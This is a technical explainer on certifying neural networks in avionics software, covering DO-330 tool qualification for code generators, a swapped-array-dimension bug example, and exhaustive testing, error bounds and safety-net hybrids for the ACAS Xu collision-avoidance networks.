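The arrays are a Parameter Data Item, separate from the code, an arrangement that Dmitriev and colleagues rejected. It lets the team retrain the network and replace the weights without changing the program. To make the code safe for any permitted weight file, the team limits the overall size of the weights in each layer and checks every new file against that limit. They also use interval bound propagation, a formal method that tracks the range of possible values from one layer to the next, to show that every result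 fits its number format.

This guarantees that a new set of weights can't cause an overflow. It doesn't show that the retrained network estimates the helicopter's weight well, which was the harder part of Dmitriev and colleagues' objection. Every retrained version would have to pass the performance tests again.

An exact match simplifies those tests, because results for the trained model then apply directly to the deployed one. On 2,110 test samples, the trained model's average error was 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight, against a limit of 3%. To estimate how much this average depends on the samples used, the team randomly resampled the errors 10,000 times and averaged each resample. This gave 99% confidence that the average error is below 2%. That confidence applies only to flights like those in the test set, and the team checked the exact match only on test samples.

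## Three ways to trust a code generator under DO-330

For their Level C weight estimator, Valot and colleagues skipped the low-level tests of the C code that runs the network. SCADE's code generator wrote that code and is qualified under DO-330, so they could rely on it to have translated the SCADE model correctly. Otherwise they would have had to review and test the code as if it were handwritten.

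An applicant without a qualified code generator can use a separate tool to check the output of an unqualified one, or use routines that have been mathematically proved correct.

### When a tool needs qualification

According to *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), the committee that wrote DO-178C wanted to encourage the use of tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. Each tool must be at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces, and qualification under DO-330 supplies the evidence for this. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. A team that fully verifies its generated code can therefore use any generator, including ACETONE, without qualifying it.

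The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the software level and on what a fault in the tool could do:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so a fault could put an error into the aircraft (Criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Verifies something, and its results also justify dropping other activities (Criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
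| Verifies something, with no further credit (Criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that checks source code against a coding standard belongs in the bottom row. A tool from Ansys, the maker of SCADE, fits the middle one. *AI Implementation based on compiling neural networks from SCADE language* (Najork, 2021) explains that the tool measures how much of a SCADE model the tests exercise, and that full coverage of the model also counts as full coverage of the generated code. The team can then skip measuring the code's coverage separately. Pothon explains that the level is stricter because DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks. A team that drops one has fewer chances to find an error, so it needs more confidence in the tool that remains.

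DO-178C requires no source code review or low-level tests at Level D, so a qualified generator would save an applicant very little work there. The choice of approach matters mainly at Level C and above.

### What TQL-1 demands and who supplies the evidence

Qualifying a generator at TQL-1 takes about as much effort as certifying flight software. Taft describes the work from the vendor's side in *Streamlining Software Development with Certifiable Code Generation*. Taft's company, AdaCore, was then still qualifying its generator, QGen, at TQL-1. QGen translates Simulink block diagrams into C or Ada. The vendor has to write detailed requirements for the tool, test it against them and define a safe subset of the modelling language. According to Pothon, the tests at TQL-1 must also exercise every outside component the tool uses, such as the operating system's routines for files and memory.

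A qualification applies only to a tool's use on a particular system, so no vendor can sell a generator that is already qualified for every project. For a commercial tool, the vendor typically supplies the evidence of how it developed and tested the tool. The applicant explains why the project needs the qualification, states what the tool must do there, installs it, confirms that it works there and deals with the certification authority. At TQL-5, the applicant can qualify the tool without the vendor's help.

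At every level, someone must also analyse how the tool's known problems affect the project. New versions need fresh evidence. Taft reports that projects therefore often stay on an old version, and that one company may end up with several versions of the same tool.

In return, the applicant no longer has to review the generated code. According to guidance in an appendix to DO-330, the qualification establishes that "what is in the model is in the code". The qualification covers six objectives for source code, including compliance with the low-level requirements and traceability to them. The applicant still has to analyse the worst-case execution time and memory use, and check that the generator processed every input file.

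The same guidance gives three ways to meet the objectives for low-level tests. The team can test the compiled code with cases written from the model, test it with cases written from the requirements behind the model, or rely on the generator's qualification together with tests on a representative set of models. Valot and colleagues chose to drop low-level tests, which is closest to the third option. That option requires the applicant to show that the representative models are equivalent to the real one for testing purposes.

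### A bug that swaps rows and columns

Mistakes in the order of array dimensions make a good test case because they are easy to make and hard to see, since the arrays can still look compatible. PyTorch, a training framework, stores an ordinary layer's weights with one row per neuron, while Keras uses one row per input. *TorchLean* (2026), which presents a system for proving properties of neural networks, lists wrong array shapes and layout assumptions among the ordinary errors behind many deep learning failures.

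The generated C code for the small network in earlier sections reads its first layer's weights row by row from a flat array. Suppose a faulty generator reads them column by column instead:

```c
sum += weights_1[2*i + j] * input[j];   /* correct */
sum += weights_1[2*j + i] * input[j];   /* rows and columns swapped */
```

Both versions use every weight exactly once and stay inside the array. They perform the same number of operations, compile without errors or warnings, and achieve the same structural coverage. They also give the same outputs for this network, because its weight matrix happens to be symmetric, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). If the second row were (0, 2), the correct output for the input (3, 1) would be 12, but the faulty program would return 6.

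Comparing the program's output with the trained model's, as in the helicopter projects, would expose the bug on almost any input. An applicant who wants to rely on the generator needs to know what else would catch it.

### A qualified generator: SCADE

SCADE is a language for embedded control software. Its rules prevent a program from allocating memory while it runs, reading a variable before it is set, or reading outside an array. Najork shows how to import a trained network as a SCADE model built from a library of layers, using LeNet-5 as the example. SCADE's code generator, KCG, translates the model into C or Ada. Ansys has qualified KCG at TQL-1, while a generator for a Level C function such as the weight estimator needs only TQL-3.

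If KCG itself swapped the dimensions, Ansys should have found the bug. The tool's requirements must include a rule for translating arrays, and a test of that rule with an asymmetric table would fail. If Ansys's tests missed the bug, a team that had dropped its own low-level tests would have to find it by testing the finished program.

KCG's qualification doesn't help if the dimensions are already wrong in the SCADE model. SCADE catches some of these errors because an array's size is part of its type. If a layer has 14 inputs and 20 neurons, SCADE rejects a table with the two numbers reversed, but it can't detect swapped rows and columns in a square table. Square tables are common in neural networks. An LSTM multiplies its previous output by a table of recurrent weights to get a list of the same length, so that table is always square. The tables between the 50-neuron layers of the ACAS Xu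 networks are also square.

In the weight estimator, a swap could also happen outside SCADE. Valot and colleagues built the algorithm in SCADE by hand and inspected it against the ONNX file, but a Python script extracted the weights. The SCADE model only declares the weights as external constants, and the linker, which joins the compiled parts of a program, supplies their values. The linker matches names but doesn't check whether the numbers are in the right order.

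Two of the team's other checks would probably also miss the mistake. The checksum shows only that the weights haven't changed since the team calculated it. The limit on the size of the weights in each layer wouldn't help if it applies to their sum, which is the same in any order. The team would find the script's mistake when it checked whether the deployed network matched the trained one bit for bit.

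### An unqualified generator with a qualified checker: Simulink

Embedded Coder, from MathWorks, generates C from Simulink models. A separate MathWorks program, Simulink Code Inspector, can then check the code. According to Scientific Computing World's *Simulink Code Inspector*, the program compares the model's blocks, parameters and settings with the code to establish that the two have the same structure. It then produces reports that link the model and the code in both directions.

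A checker costs less to qualify than a generator because a faulty checker can miss an error but can't introduce one into the aircraft. Even at Level A, it therefore needs TQL-4 at most. MathWorks' *Simulink Code Inspector and Polyspace Qualified under DO-330* (2015) reports that the company's Code Inspector met TQL-4 in an audit for an aircraft programme under Transport Canada, the Canadian authority.

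Pothon lists what an applicant has to consider when a qualified tool checks an unqualified generator. The checker must cover every objective that applies to the generated code, and the team must run it with the right settings. The generator must not interfere with the checker, and no single mistake may affect both. Separate teams or different technical methods reduce that risk, while shared libraries increase it.

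Embedded Coder and the Code Inspector come from the same company, so an applicant should ask what they share. MATLAB, the environment on which Simulink is built, stores tables column by column, while C programmers usually store them row by row, so both tools could plausibly make the same mistake about the order of an array.

If Embedded Coder alone swapped the dimensions, the Code Inspector should report that the code doesn't match the block. The Code Inspector would miss the swap if it had the same fault. It would also miss a swap made during the network's import into Simulink, because the model and the code would then agree.

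It is unclear which neural network layers the Code Inspector can check. MathWorks provides a function that exports a trained network as Simulink blocks, including fully connected, convolution and ReLU layers. MathWorks' *Deep Learning with Simulink* confirms that these blocks support code generation, but the Code Inspector may not be able to check the resulting code. MathWorks' *List of Deep Learning Layer Blocks and Subsystems* recommends the blocks only for networks with few parameters and warns that the export function handles a limited set of layers. For other layers, the function inserts placeholders that users can replace with ordinary Simulink blocks, as MathWorks' *Implement Unsupported Deep Learning Layer Blocks* explains.

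An applicant would therefore need confirmation from the vendor for every block in the network. As an example of how detailed this evidence is, MathWorks' *Bug Fixes in R2026b Prerelease* reports that the qualification kit for the Code Inspector lacked a test for one block, which converts characters to text. It also describes a prediction function that returned certain array dimensions in the wrong order.

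The nuclear industry has an example of a more independent checker. Kreckel and Bérard's *Certified Translation in TXS Core* describes how the French company Framatome generates C code for reactor control from block diagrams. A second program, written in a different programming language to avoid shared faults, reconstructs the diagram from the code. It checks that the blocks and the signals between them match the original, and that the code runs each block before any block that needs its result.

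For a neural network, a check like this would find layers that were missing or in the wrong order. It would not find swapped dimensions inside a layer's matrix routine, because Framatome's method assumes the routine for each block is already qualified. Someone would have to verify that routine separately.

### Proved operators: SONNX

The stricter ONNX profile that Jenn described comes from SONNX (Safe ONNX), a working group that includes Airbus, Thales and ONERA. The group wants to define each operator precisely enough for a mathematical proof. Ordinary ONNX does not allow such proofs because, as *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) points out, it still has no formal semantics, that is, no mathematical definition of what each model computes.

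*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code that accompanies a 2026 paper from the group, shows the method for a small set of operators:

1. The developers describe the operator for human readers, in words, as a formula and with examples.
2. They write the formula in Why3, a language for proving programs correct.
3. They write a second version in Why3, with arrays laid out as in C, and prove that it always gives the result the formula requires. This is called refinement.
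4. Why3 turns the second version into C code.

For the layer in the swapped-dimensions example, the formula multiplies the weight in row i and column j by input j and adds up the products. Code that reads the array column by column uses a different weight, so the proof fails. The symmetric table hid this bug in testing, but the proof has to hold for every table of weights.

If the developers had swapped the dimensions in the formula as well, the proof would still succeed, so someone has to review the formula against the description. An example with an asymmetric table would make the mistake easy to spot.

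DO-330 still applies to the tools that carry out the proof and produce the C code. If nobody checks the proofs, the proving software must be qualified as a verification tool. The program that translates Why3 into C produces flight code, so at Level C it would need to be qualified to TQL-3 unless someone verified its output.

*Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, a student project by Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro at the University of Minho, which belongs to the group, has started on that verification. The students used another proof tool, Frama-C, to prove that the generated C code for two simple operators never reads outside an array or overflows an integer. The swapped code would pass this check because it stays inside the array. Their next aim was to prove that the C code matches the Why3 definitions, which would expose a swap. Frama-C ran out of time on code that allocates memory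 as it runs.

A proof for each operator doesn't show that a program connects the operators correctly. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes a second paper from the group that covers the whole graph. Its mathematical definition leaves some freedom in how a graph executes, and the developers prove that their implementation is deterministic and agrees with the definition.

Valot and colleagues call SONNX promising but chose not to use it, although Valot also co-wrote a paper on the profile. They object that it is useful only with qualified import tools and code generators, that few machine learning developers use the format, and that fixing each operator's algorithm prevents optimisation for particular hardware. Critical Software would address the last objection by testing optimised code against the proved version. This is a sensible use of the proofs, but the evidence for the optimised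 code would then come only from tests.

Another possibility is to prove the optimised code itself correct. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), language models wrote GPU code for 30 tasks, and proof tools checked it. Claude Opus 5 produced code equivalent to the original for every task. The code must also keep parallel threads from interfering with each other, but neither of the two models tested could prove this for all 30 tasks. For matrix products, the specification even included the order of the additions. A complete proof of the output would remove the need to qualify the language model as a code generator, which nobody could do.

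### Exporters, compilers and training tools

All three approaches start from a model already converted to the right format, so they would reproduce any error introduced during export. Pothon places tools that generate parameter data in the same category as code generators. By that reasoning, Valot and colleagues' Python script would need TQL-3 for a Level C function if nobody verified its output. Their bit-for-bit comparison verifies the output, which for a script takes far less effort than qualification.

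An ONNX file can load without being valid. According to the ONNX project's security documentation, loading a model doesn't run the format's checker, so users have to run it themselves. Even a valid file can contain weights in the wrong order.

Compilers also produce flight code, but applicants rarely qualify them because they test the compiled program on the target computer instead. Framatome uses CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. Kreckel and Bérard cite independent studies in which its bug rate was orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers. Valot and colleagues also tried CompCert, and all four of their builds matched the trained model exactly, even with optimisation switched on. But a proved compiler would still reproduce the swapped line of C in the machine code.

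The training framework is a harder case because the weights it produces end up in the aircraft. TensorFlow and PyTorch are too large and too often updated for qualification to be realistic, even at TQL-3. An applicant can argue that qualification isn't necessary because the team verifies the framework's output by testing the trained network. In the arrangement Dmitriev and colleagues proposed for Level D, training also takes place at system level, where DO-178C's tool criteria don't apply.

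*Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai et al., 2023) proposes extending the criteria to tools for training networks and managing data. It presents qualification as a way to make up for some of the gaps in verifying neural networks, which include traceability and coverage. This argument is weak for training programs, because a correct program can still produce a bad network from bad data, and a slightly faulty one can produce a good network. Testing the trained network is therefore more informative than qualifying the program that trained it.

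The argument is much stronger for tools that handle the test data. If a script copies test images into the training set, or counts some correct detections twice, the network's score will be too high, and later tests on the same data won't reveal the error. Because such a tool can hide an error but can't put one into the flight code, TQL-5 would be reasonable, and a team can manage that on its own. Labelling tools need similar care if they label test images automatically and nobody reviews the labels. If people choose the labels and others check them, the tool hardly needs qualification.

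None of this evidence concerns whether the network learned the right function. Najork's slides include a network that flies a simulated aircraft between waypoints. After the first round of training, it ignored the measured yaw angle and had not learned to control yaw, the direction in which the nose points. KCG would still have translated this network into C correctly. The developers noticed the problem by examining how the network's commands depended on its inputs, and they retrained it.

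## ACAS Xu: testing a network on every input

A team that could run a network on every possible input and compare each answer with the right one would not need to argue about what the network had learned. Most networks have far too many inputs for this, and usually nobody has a list of right answers. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is a rare case where such a list exists, because its designers calculated the right advisories and stored them in tables before anyone trained a network to imitate them.

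### What DO-178C says about exhaustive testing

DO-178C covers exhaustive input testing as an alternative method in section 12.3.1. An applicant may use it in place of another verification activity if the software is simple and isolated enough that its inputs and outputs have known bounds. The applicant has to define every valid input and output, show by analysis that the inputs are isolated, justify the test cases, and supply the tests and their results.

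The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, shows that this text hasn't changed since the 1992 version. The 2011 version added that applicants should agree with the authority, case by case, on the use of such methods. It also lets them justify an alternative method with an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim.

Whether exhaustive testing is possible depends mainly on the number of bits in the input. Two 12-bit sensor readings have 2²⁴ combinations, or 16.8 million, which a computer can test in 17 seconds at a million tests a second. Five 16-bit readings have 2⁸⁰ combinations, about 10²⁴, which would take 38 million years at a billion tests a second. A greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has about 10²⁴¹ possible values.

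These counts assume that the output depends only on the current input. The US nuclear regulator has a stricter definition, quoted in a report from Idaho National Laboratory: a system is fully tested only if the tests cover every combination of inputs and every possible sequence of internal states. ACAS Xu's decision depends on one item from the past, the previous advisory, which its designers treat as another input. A recurrent network that ran continuously and never cleared its memory would be much harder to test.

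### Tables as a complete specification

ACAS Xu chooses among five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers modeled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next situation for every possible action. From this model they calculated a score for each advisory in each situation and stored the scores in tables. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the current situation and picks the advisory with the best score.

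Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. According to *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), the neural version has 45 networks because its developers trained a separate one for each combination of nine time intervals and five previous advisories. Each network therefore takes only the other five quantities as inputs.

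The developers wanted to save memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the tables need at least 4 GiB of memory, even after heavy thinning, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. By one account, the 45 networks reduced the requirement from 4 GB to 150 MB. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) gives a much larger reduction, by a factor of 1,000.

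The larger reduction fits the size of the networks better. A network with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs has 13,305 weights and biases. At four bytes each, 45 such networks need 2.4 MB. The rest of the 150 MB may come from the program that runs them or from a bulky file format.

The tables supply the training data and also give the right answer at every stored point, so an applicant can check the network at all of them instead of estimating an error rate from a sample. The developers can train and test on the same data because the network is meant to memorise the table. That would be a serious mistake with a camera network, which might memorise the images.

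A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a stored point. The original system interpolates between the scores at neighbouring points, so situations between them have a right answer too. A team can calculate that answer for any one of these situations, but it can't test them all.

### A bound on the error between grid points

A team can still draw conclusions about untested inputs if it knows how fast the outputs can change. Let e(x) be the difference between the network's output and the table's for the input x. Let E be the largest difference at any grid point, L a limit on how fast the difference can change, and d the greatest distance from any input to its nearest grid point. Then for every input:

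|e(x)| ≤ E + L·d

Suppose a network estimates the fuel in a tank from the height of the fuel surface. A team compares its output with a table at heights 0.5 cm apart and finds a largest difference of 2 kg. Every height is within 0.25 cm of a tested one. If the network's output can change by at most 12 kg per centimetre and the table's by at most 10, their difference can change by at most 22 kg per centimetre. The error at any height is therefore at most 2 + 22 × 0.25 = 7.5 kg.

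*Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) presented this kind of test for networks that replace large tables. The main application was fuel gauging, and Zakrzewski worked on fuel systems at the aerospace company Goodrich.

The slope limit has to come from the network itself, since no number of tests can rule out a steep spike between two of them. Zakrzewski, in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent, calculates it from the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and ReLU, the formula multiplies the size of each neuron's output weight by the length of its row of input weights, then adds up the results. The small network from earlier sections has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) and output weights 2 and 4, so its slope limit is:

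2 × √2 + 4 × √5 ≈ 11.8

The steepest slope this network reaches is 8.9, when only its second neuron is active. The formula gives a higher number because it assumes that both neurons push the output in the same direction at full strength. That number is a safe upper bound, but the overestimate tends to grow with the number of neurons.

The patent also contains a sharper bound. In the fuel example, the slope limit of 22 assumes that the network's output could rise while the table's falls, which is very unlikely if the two agree at every tested height. A team can measure both slopes at the tested heights as well as both values. Suppose the slopes there differ by at most 0.5 kg per centimetre, and that this difference can change by at most 1 kg per centimetre for each centimetre of height. The error is then at most:

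2 + 0.5 × 0.25 + ½ × 1 × 0.25² ≈ 2.16 kg

That is barely more than the error at the tested heights, and far below 7.5 kg. But the sharper bound requires the network's slope to change gradually. Zakrzewski's networks meet this condition because their activation functions are smooth, whereas the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. A ReLU network therefore needs the cruder bound wherever a neuron might switch on or off between grid points.

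### The fuel gauge

The simplest fuel-gauging network replaces a table that converts three numbers describing the fuel surface into a fuel quantity. A more ambitious version estimates the quantity directly from sensor signals, such as pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of an ultrasonic pulse. Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, extended the method to these estimators.

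The patent places the grid over the physical state of the tank, which might consist of two tilt angles, the fuel height, the temperature and the acceleration, because a grid over the sensor readings would include many combinations that can never occur. For each state, a simulation calculates the sensor readings and the true amount of fuel. The network estimates the fuel from those readings, and the team compares the estimate with the true amount. The team multiplies the slope limit for the sensors by the slope limit for the network to get a limit for the whole chain from tank state to fuel estimate. Sensor noise can add an error to the estimate of at most the network's slope limit times the size of the largest noise.

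This guarantee depends on the simulation being accurate. If the simulated tank has the wrong shape, the network will match the simulation but misreport how much fuel is in the real tank. Zakrzewski accepts that the authority might have to certify the simulation and the sensors along with the network.

Zakrzewski also argues that nobody needs to examine the training, since a trained network is just another way of storing a function and should be no harder to certify than a table. This conflicts with ED-324, much of which covers data and training. Zakrzewski is right when a trusted reference function covers every valid input, because if the network's output is provably close to the reference everywhere, it doesn't matter how the network got its weights. The argument doesn't apply to a camera network, which has no such reference.

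### Many inputs and abrupt changes

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, gives the number of tests for a fairly coarse grid with 21 values per input, on a computer that performs 20 million tests a second:

| Inputs | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | 0.2 seconds |
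| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

A computer 21 times faster can handle only one more input in the same time. The bound also gets worse with each added input, because the centre of a grid cell is further from its corners. With a grid spacing of 1, that distance is 0.5 for one input, 1.1 for five and 2.2 for twenty.

Valot and colleagues' smaller weight estimator takes 14 flight parameters at 25 time steps as input, or 350 numbers. A grid with only two values for each number would have more than 10¹⁰⁵ points. For problems of this size, Zakrzewski used random sampling, which gives a probability instead of a guarantee.

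ACAS Xu has few enough inputs for a grid, but the aircraft follows the advisory with the best score, and the bound on the error in each score doesn't always guarantee which advisory that is. Suppose that at some grid point the network's score for "strong left" leads the next best by 10 points, and that this lead can shrink by at most 4 points per 100 feet. The network's advisory then can't change within 250 feet of that point. If the lead is only 1 point, the guarantee extends just 25 feet. Where two advisories are tied, there is no guarantee, and even a tiny error can change the result.

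The scores in the original tables also change very steeply at short range, where a wrong advisory is most dangerous. An advisory's score there can go quickly from 0 to 15,000. A slope limit large enough to allow for this gives a bound too loose to be useful, unless the team calculates separate limits for each part of the table.

### Rounding the inputs

A designer can remove the gaps between grid points by rounding every input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. The network then has a finite list of possible inputs, so a team can run it on all of them. Jia and Rinard (2021) proposed this for ACAS Xu in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. The rounded system gives the same answer for all inputs that round to the same grid point. Jia and Rinard cite simulations in which this approach was accurate enough for collision avoidance.

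This design fits DO-178C's section on exhaustive testing much better than the original network does. The rounding step is a short handwritten routine, so the applicant can verify it by ordinary means and then treat the network as an isolated component with a known list of inputs. An authority would still have to accept that a component with hundreds of neurons is "simple", and the standard gives little guidance on how to decide that.

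Running the network on every input shows which ones it gets wrong. The team could then retrain the network until no errors remain, or store the correct answers for those inputs and use them in flight.

### Hybrids that fall back on the table

Christensen and colleagues call this design a safety net. They work at the German Aerospace Center and published the first open-source version in August 2026. They built it in four steps:

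1. They trained a network on every point of the table.
2. They ran the trained network on every point again and compared its advisory with the table's.
3. They stored each point where the two differed, with the right advisory, in a list of exceptions.
4. In operation, the program rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the list. If the point isn't there, the program runs the network.

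The tests used two simplified open-source systems based on early prototypes. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each. VCAS gives vertical advisories and has nine networks with about 4.05 million grid points each.

To find the smallest combination of network and list, they tried 120 network designs and trained each one five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Training a network to output only the winning advisory, instead of the scores for all of them, shortened the typical list by at least a factor of ten, particularly for small networks. The final versions were as follows:

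| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average running time on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on performance with new inputs, because the full set of inputs is already listed and none can be new.

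Their claim about memory is much weaker. They compare the totals with the 4 GiB needed for a table-based ACAS X and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are far smaller than the full system. HCAS has 2.15 million grid points, and its program needs only the right advisory at each one. A plain array with one byte per point would take 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the HCAS safety net. The VCAS array would take 35 MiB, less than a sixth of the size of the VCAS safety net. Either array would also be simpler to certify, because it would contain no neural network.

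Christensen and colleagues chose a format that is easy to audit. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the one-byte array but not smaller than an array that packed two advisories into each byte.

The design makes more sense for larger tables. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each partition, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If the network still got 99.65% of them right, the list would have about 4.2 million exceptions. Stored as five 4-byte coordinates and a one-byte advisory, they would take 88 MB, compared with 1.2 GB for the plain array. Forty such partitions would still need 3.5 GB, so a version for today's flight computers would require more accurate networks or a much more compact list. They warn that their sizes are not a reliable guide to the size of a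 production system.

The guarantee also doesn't establish that rounding is safe. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5°. For an aircraft 50,000 feet away, a 4.5° change shifts its position sideways by about 3,900 feet. The exception list can't correct this, because it contains the right advisory for the rounded situation, not the real one.

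The team would also have to repeat the comparison on the flight code. At a point where two scores are almost equal, the exported network may round differently from the trained one and output a different advisory. If the trained network was right there, the point isn't on the list, so nothing would correct the mistake. The running times are averages from a desktop computer, so they give no upper limit for an aircraft's processor.

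An earlier hybrid, from 2021, avoided rounding. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, its developers divided the input space into boxes with table entries at the corners. For each box, they tried to prove that the network could produce only advisories consistent with the table's. If the proof failed, they added the box to the safety net. The guarantee therefore covers whole boxes, including the space between grid points.

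The developers fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value of the time to loss of vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes instead of the about 37 billion needed for all five inputs. A quick approximate method dealt with most of the boxes in about 15 minutes, but exact solvers needed two to three days for the rest.

### Proofs in place of tests

The exact solvers came out of research on ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex (2017) as the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks. The user states a property, such as a limit on a score for all situations in which the other aircraft is far away and slow, and the solver searches for an input that violates it. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

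Suppose both inputs to the small network lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 8. Interval bound propagation, the method Valot and colleagues used to check for overflow, gives a range of 0 to 1.5 for the first neuron's result, a, and 0 to 2 for the second's, b. The upper bound on the output, 2a + 4b − 1, is therefore 10. This doesn't show whether the property holds, because the method ignores that the two neurons share their inputs and can't both reach their maximum at once.

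An exact solver uses the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once that choice is fixed for every neuron, the whole network is a linear formula, whose maximum is easy to find:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 5 |
| off | on | 7 |
| on | off | 2 |
| off | off | impossible for these inputs |

The output never exceeds 7, so the property holds. Two neurons give four cases, but an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons gives 2³⁰⁰, about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most of these cases in large groups, for example by showing that a neuron is always on in the region of interest. How well this works varies greatly between properties.

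*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons because the problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. A network's size is only a rough guide, since a large network can be easier to verify over a small region than a small network over a large one. Approximate methods scale further but often return no answer, as with the limit of 8. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for air-to-air collision avoidance, which concluded that none was both complete and scalable.

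ACAS Xu networks are small enough for exact solvers, but the published proofs cover only part of what an applicant would need. Reluplex examined ten properties that are sensible to expect of any collision-avoidance system. A network could satisfy all ten and still disagree with the lookup table in thousands of situations. Apart from the restricted hybrid of 2021, nobody appears to have proved that a network agrees with the table throughout its input space.

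Even full agreement would not show that the advisories keep the aircraft apart. ACAS Xu issues a new advisory every second, and each one changes the next situation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* analyzes this whole loop. The researchers rounded the aircraft's states to a finite set, then worked backwards from the unsafe ones to find which earlier states could lead to them. The early networks were unsafe, as the title indicates. Christensen and colleagues report that earlier researchers did prove properties of the loop for the networks in HCAS and VCAS.

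An applicant needs both kinds of analysis. Comparing a network with the table shows whether the network reproduces the specification, but a perfect copy will repeat any bad advisory in the table. Analysing the loop tests whether the advisories are safe to follow.

### Proofs about real numbers

A solver usually treats a network as exact arithmetic on real numbers, so its proofs may not hold for the flight code, which rounds. For example, a solver could prove that "strong left" always scores higher than "weak left" in some region even if the lead were only 10⁻⁹ at some point. A deviation as small as the helicopter estimators' could reverse the order of the two scores there.

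The remedy is to prove that "strong left" leads by more than 2ε, where ε is the most that any score in the flight code can deviate anywhere in the region. This stronger property is false where advisories nearly tie, so the solver will report a violation there even if the code's output is always correct.

The solver also rounds its calculations. Jia and Rinard warn that verifiers of this kind are vulnerable to floating-point error, so the solver could miss a real violation. Like the proof tools for SONNX, it would need qualification unless someone checked its results.

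Running the flight program on every rounded input avoids both problems, because the test executes the same instructions on the same numbers as the aircraft will. For the full ACAS Xu, testing a partition's 1.2 billion states at 20 microseconds each would take about seven hours on a desktop processor. The aircraft's processor would be slower, but a team could divide the work among several processors of the same type.

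## Coverage measures for neural networks and what experiments found

A team that can run its network on every rounded input, as with ACAS Xu, knows when testing is complete. Other teams need another way to judge whether they have tested enough. For ordinary flight software, DO-178C relies partly on structural coverage. Engineers can easily reach full structural coverage of a neural network's code, but this means very little, so researchers have instead proposed measuring how thoroughly tests exercise the neurons or the range of inputs.

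### What an untested line can reveal

Suppose the program that opens the cabin doors contains two extra lines:

```c
if (maintenance_mode)
    open_doors = 1;
```

No requirement covers maintenance, so no test switches this mode on, and a coverage tool reports that the second line never ran. Either the testers overlooked a requirement, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. If ground staff do need to open the doors without an order from the crew, the engineers would write the missing requirement and a test for it, and would probably notice that the line also opens the doors in flight.

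Coverage helps with conventional software because the program's behaviour depends on its branches, and an engineer can read an untested line and work out what it is for. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody can read this way.

### One neuron in C

A single ReLU neuron with two inputs could look like this:

```c
float neuron(float x1, float x2)
{
    float z = W1*x1 + W2*x2 + B;
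    if (z > 0.0f)
        return z;
    return 0.0f;
}
```

The decision has only one condition, so two tests achieve full MC/DC, one where z is positive and one where it isn't. With weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) give z = 2.5 and z = −1.5. Changing the weights to 5 and −2 gives z = 13.5 and z = −0.5 for the same inputs, so coverage is still 100% even though the neuron computes a different function. A suitable pair of tests exists for any weights that aren't all zero.

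A programmer could also write the neuron with the C library's maximum function:

```c
return fmaxf(0.0f, W1*x1 + W2*x2 + B);
```

This version has no decision to cover, so one test is enough. (The library routine may contain a branch, but every neuron in the program shares it.) Both versions compute the same function, so the number of tests needed depends on the programmer's style.

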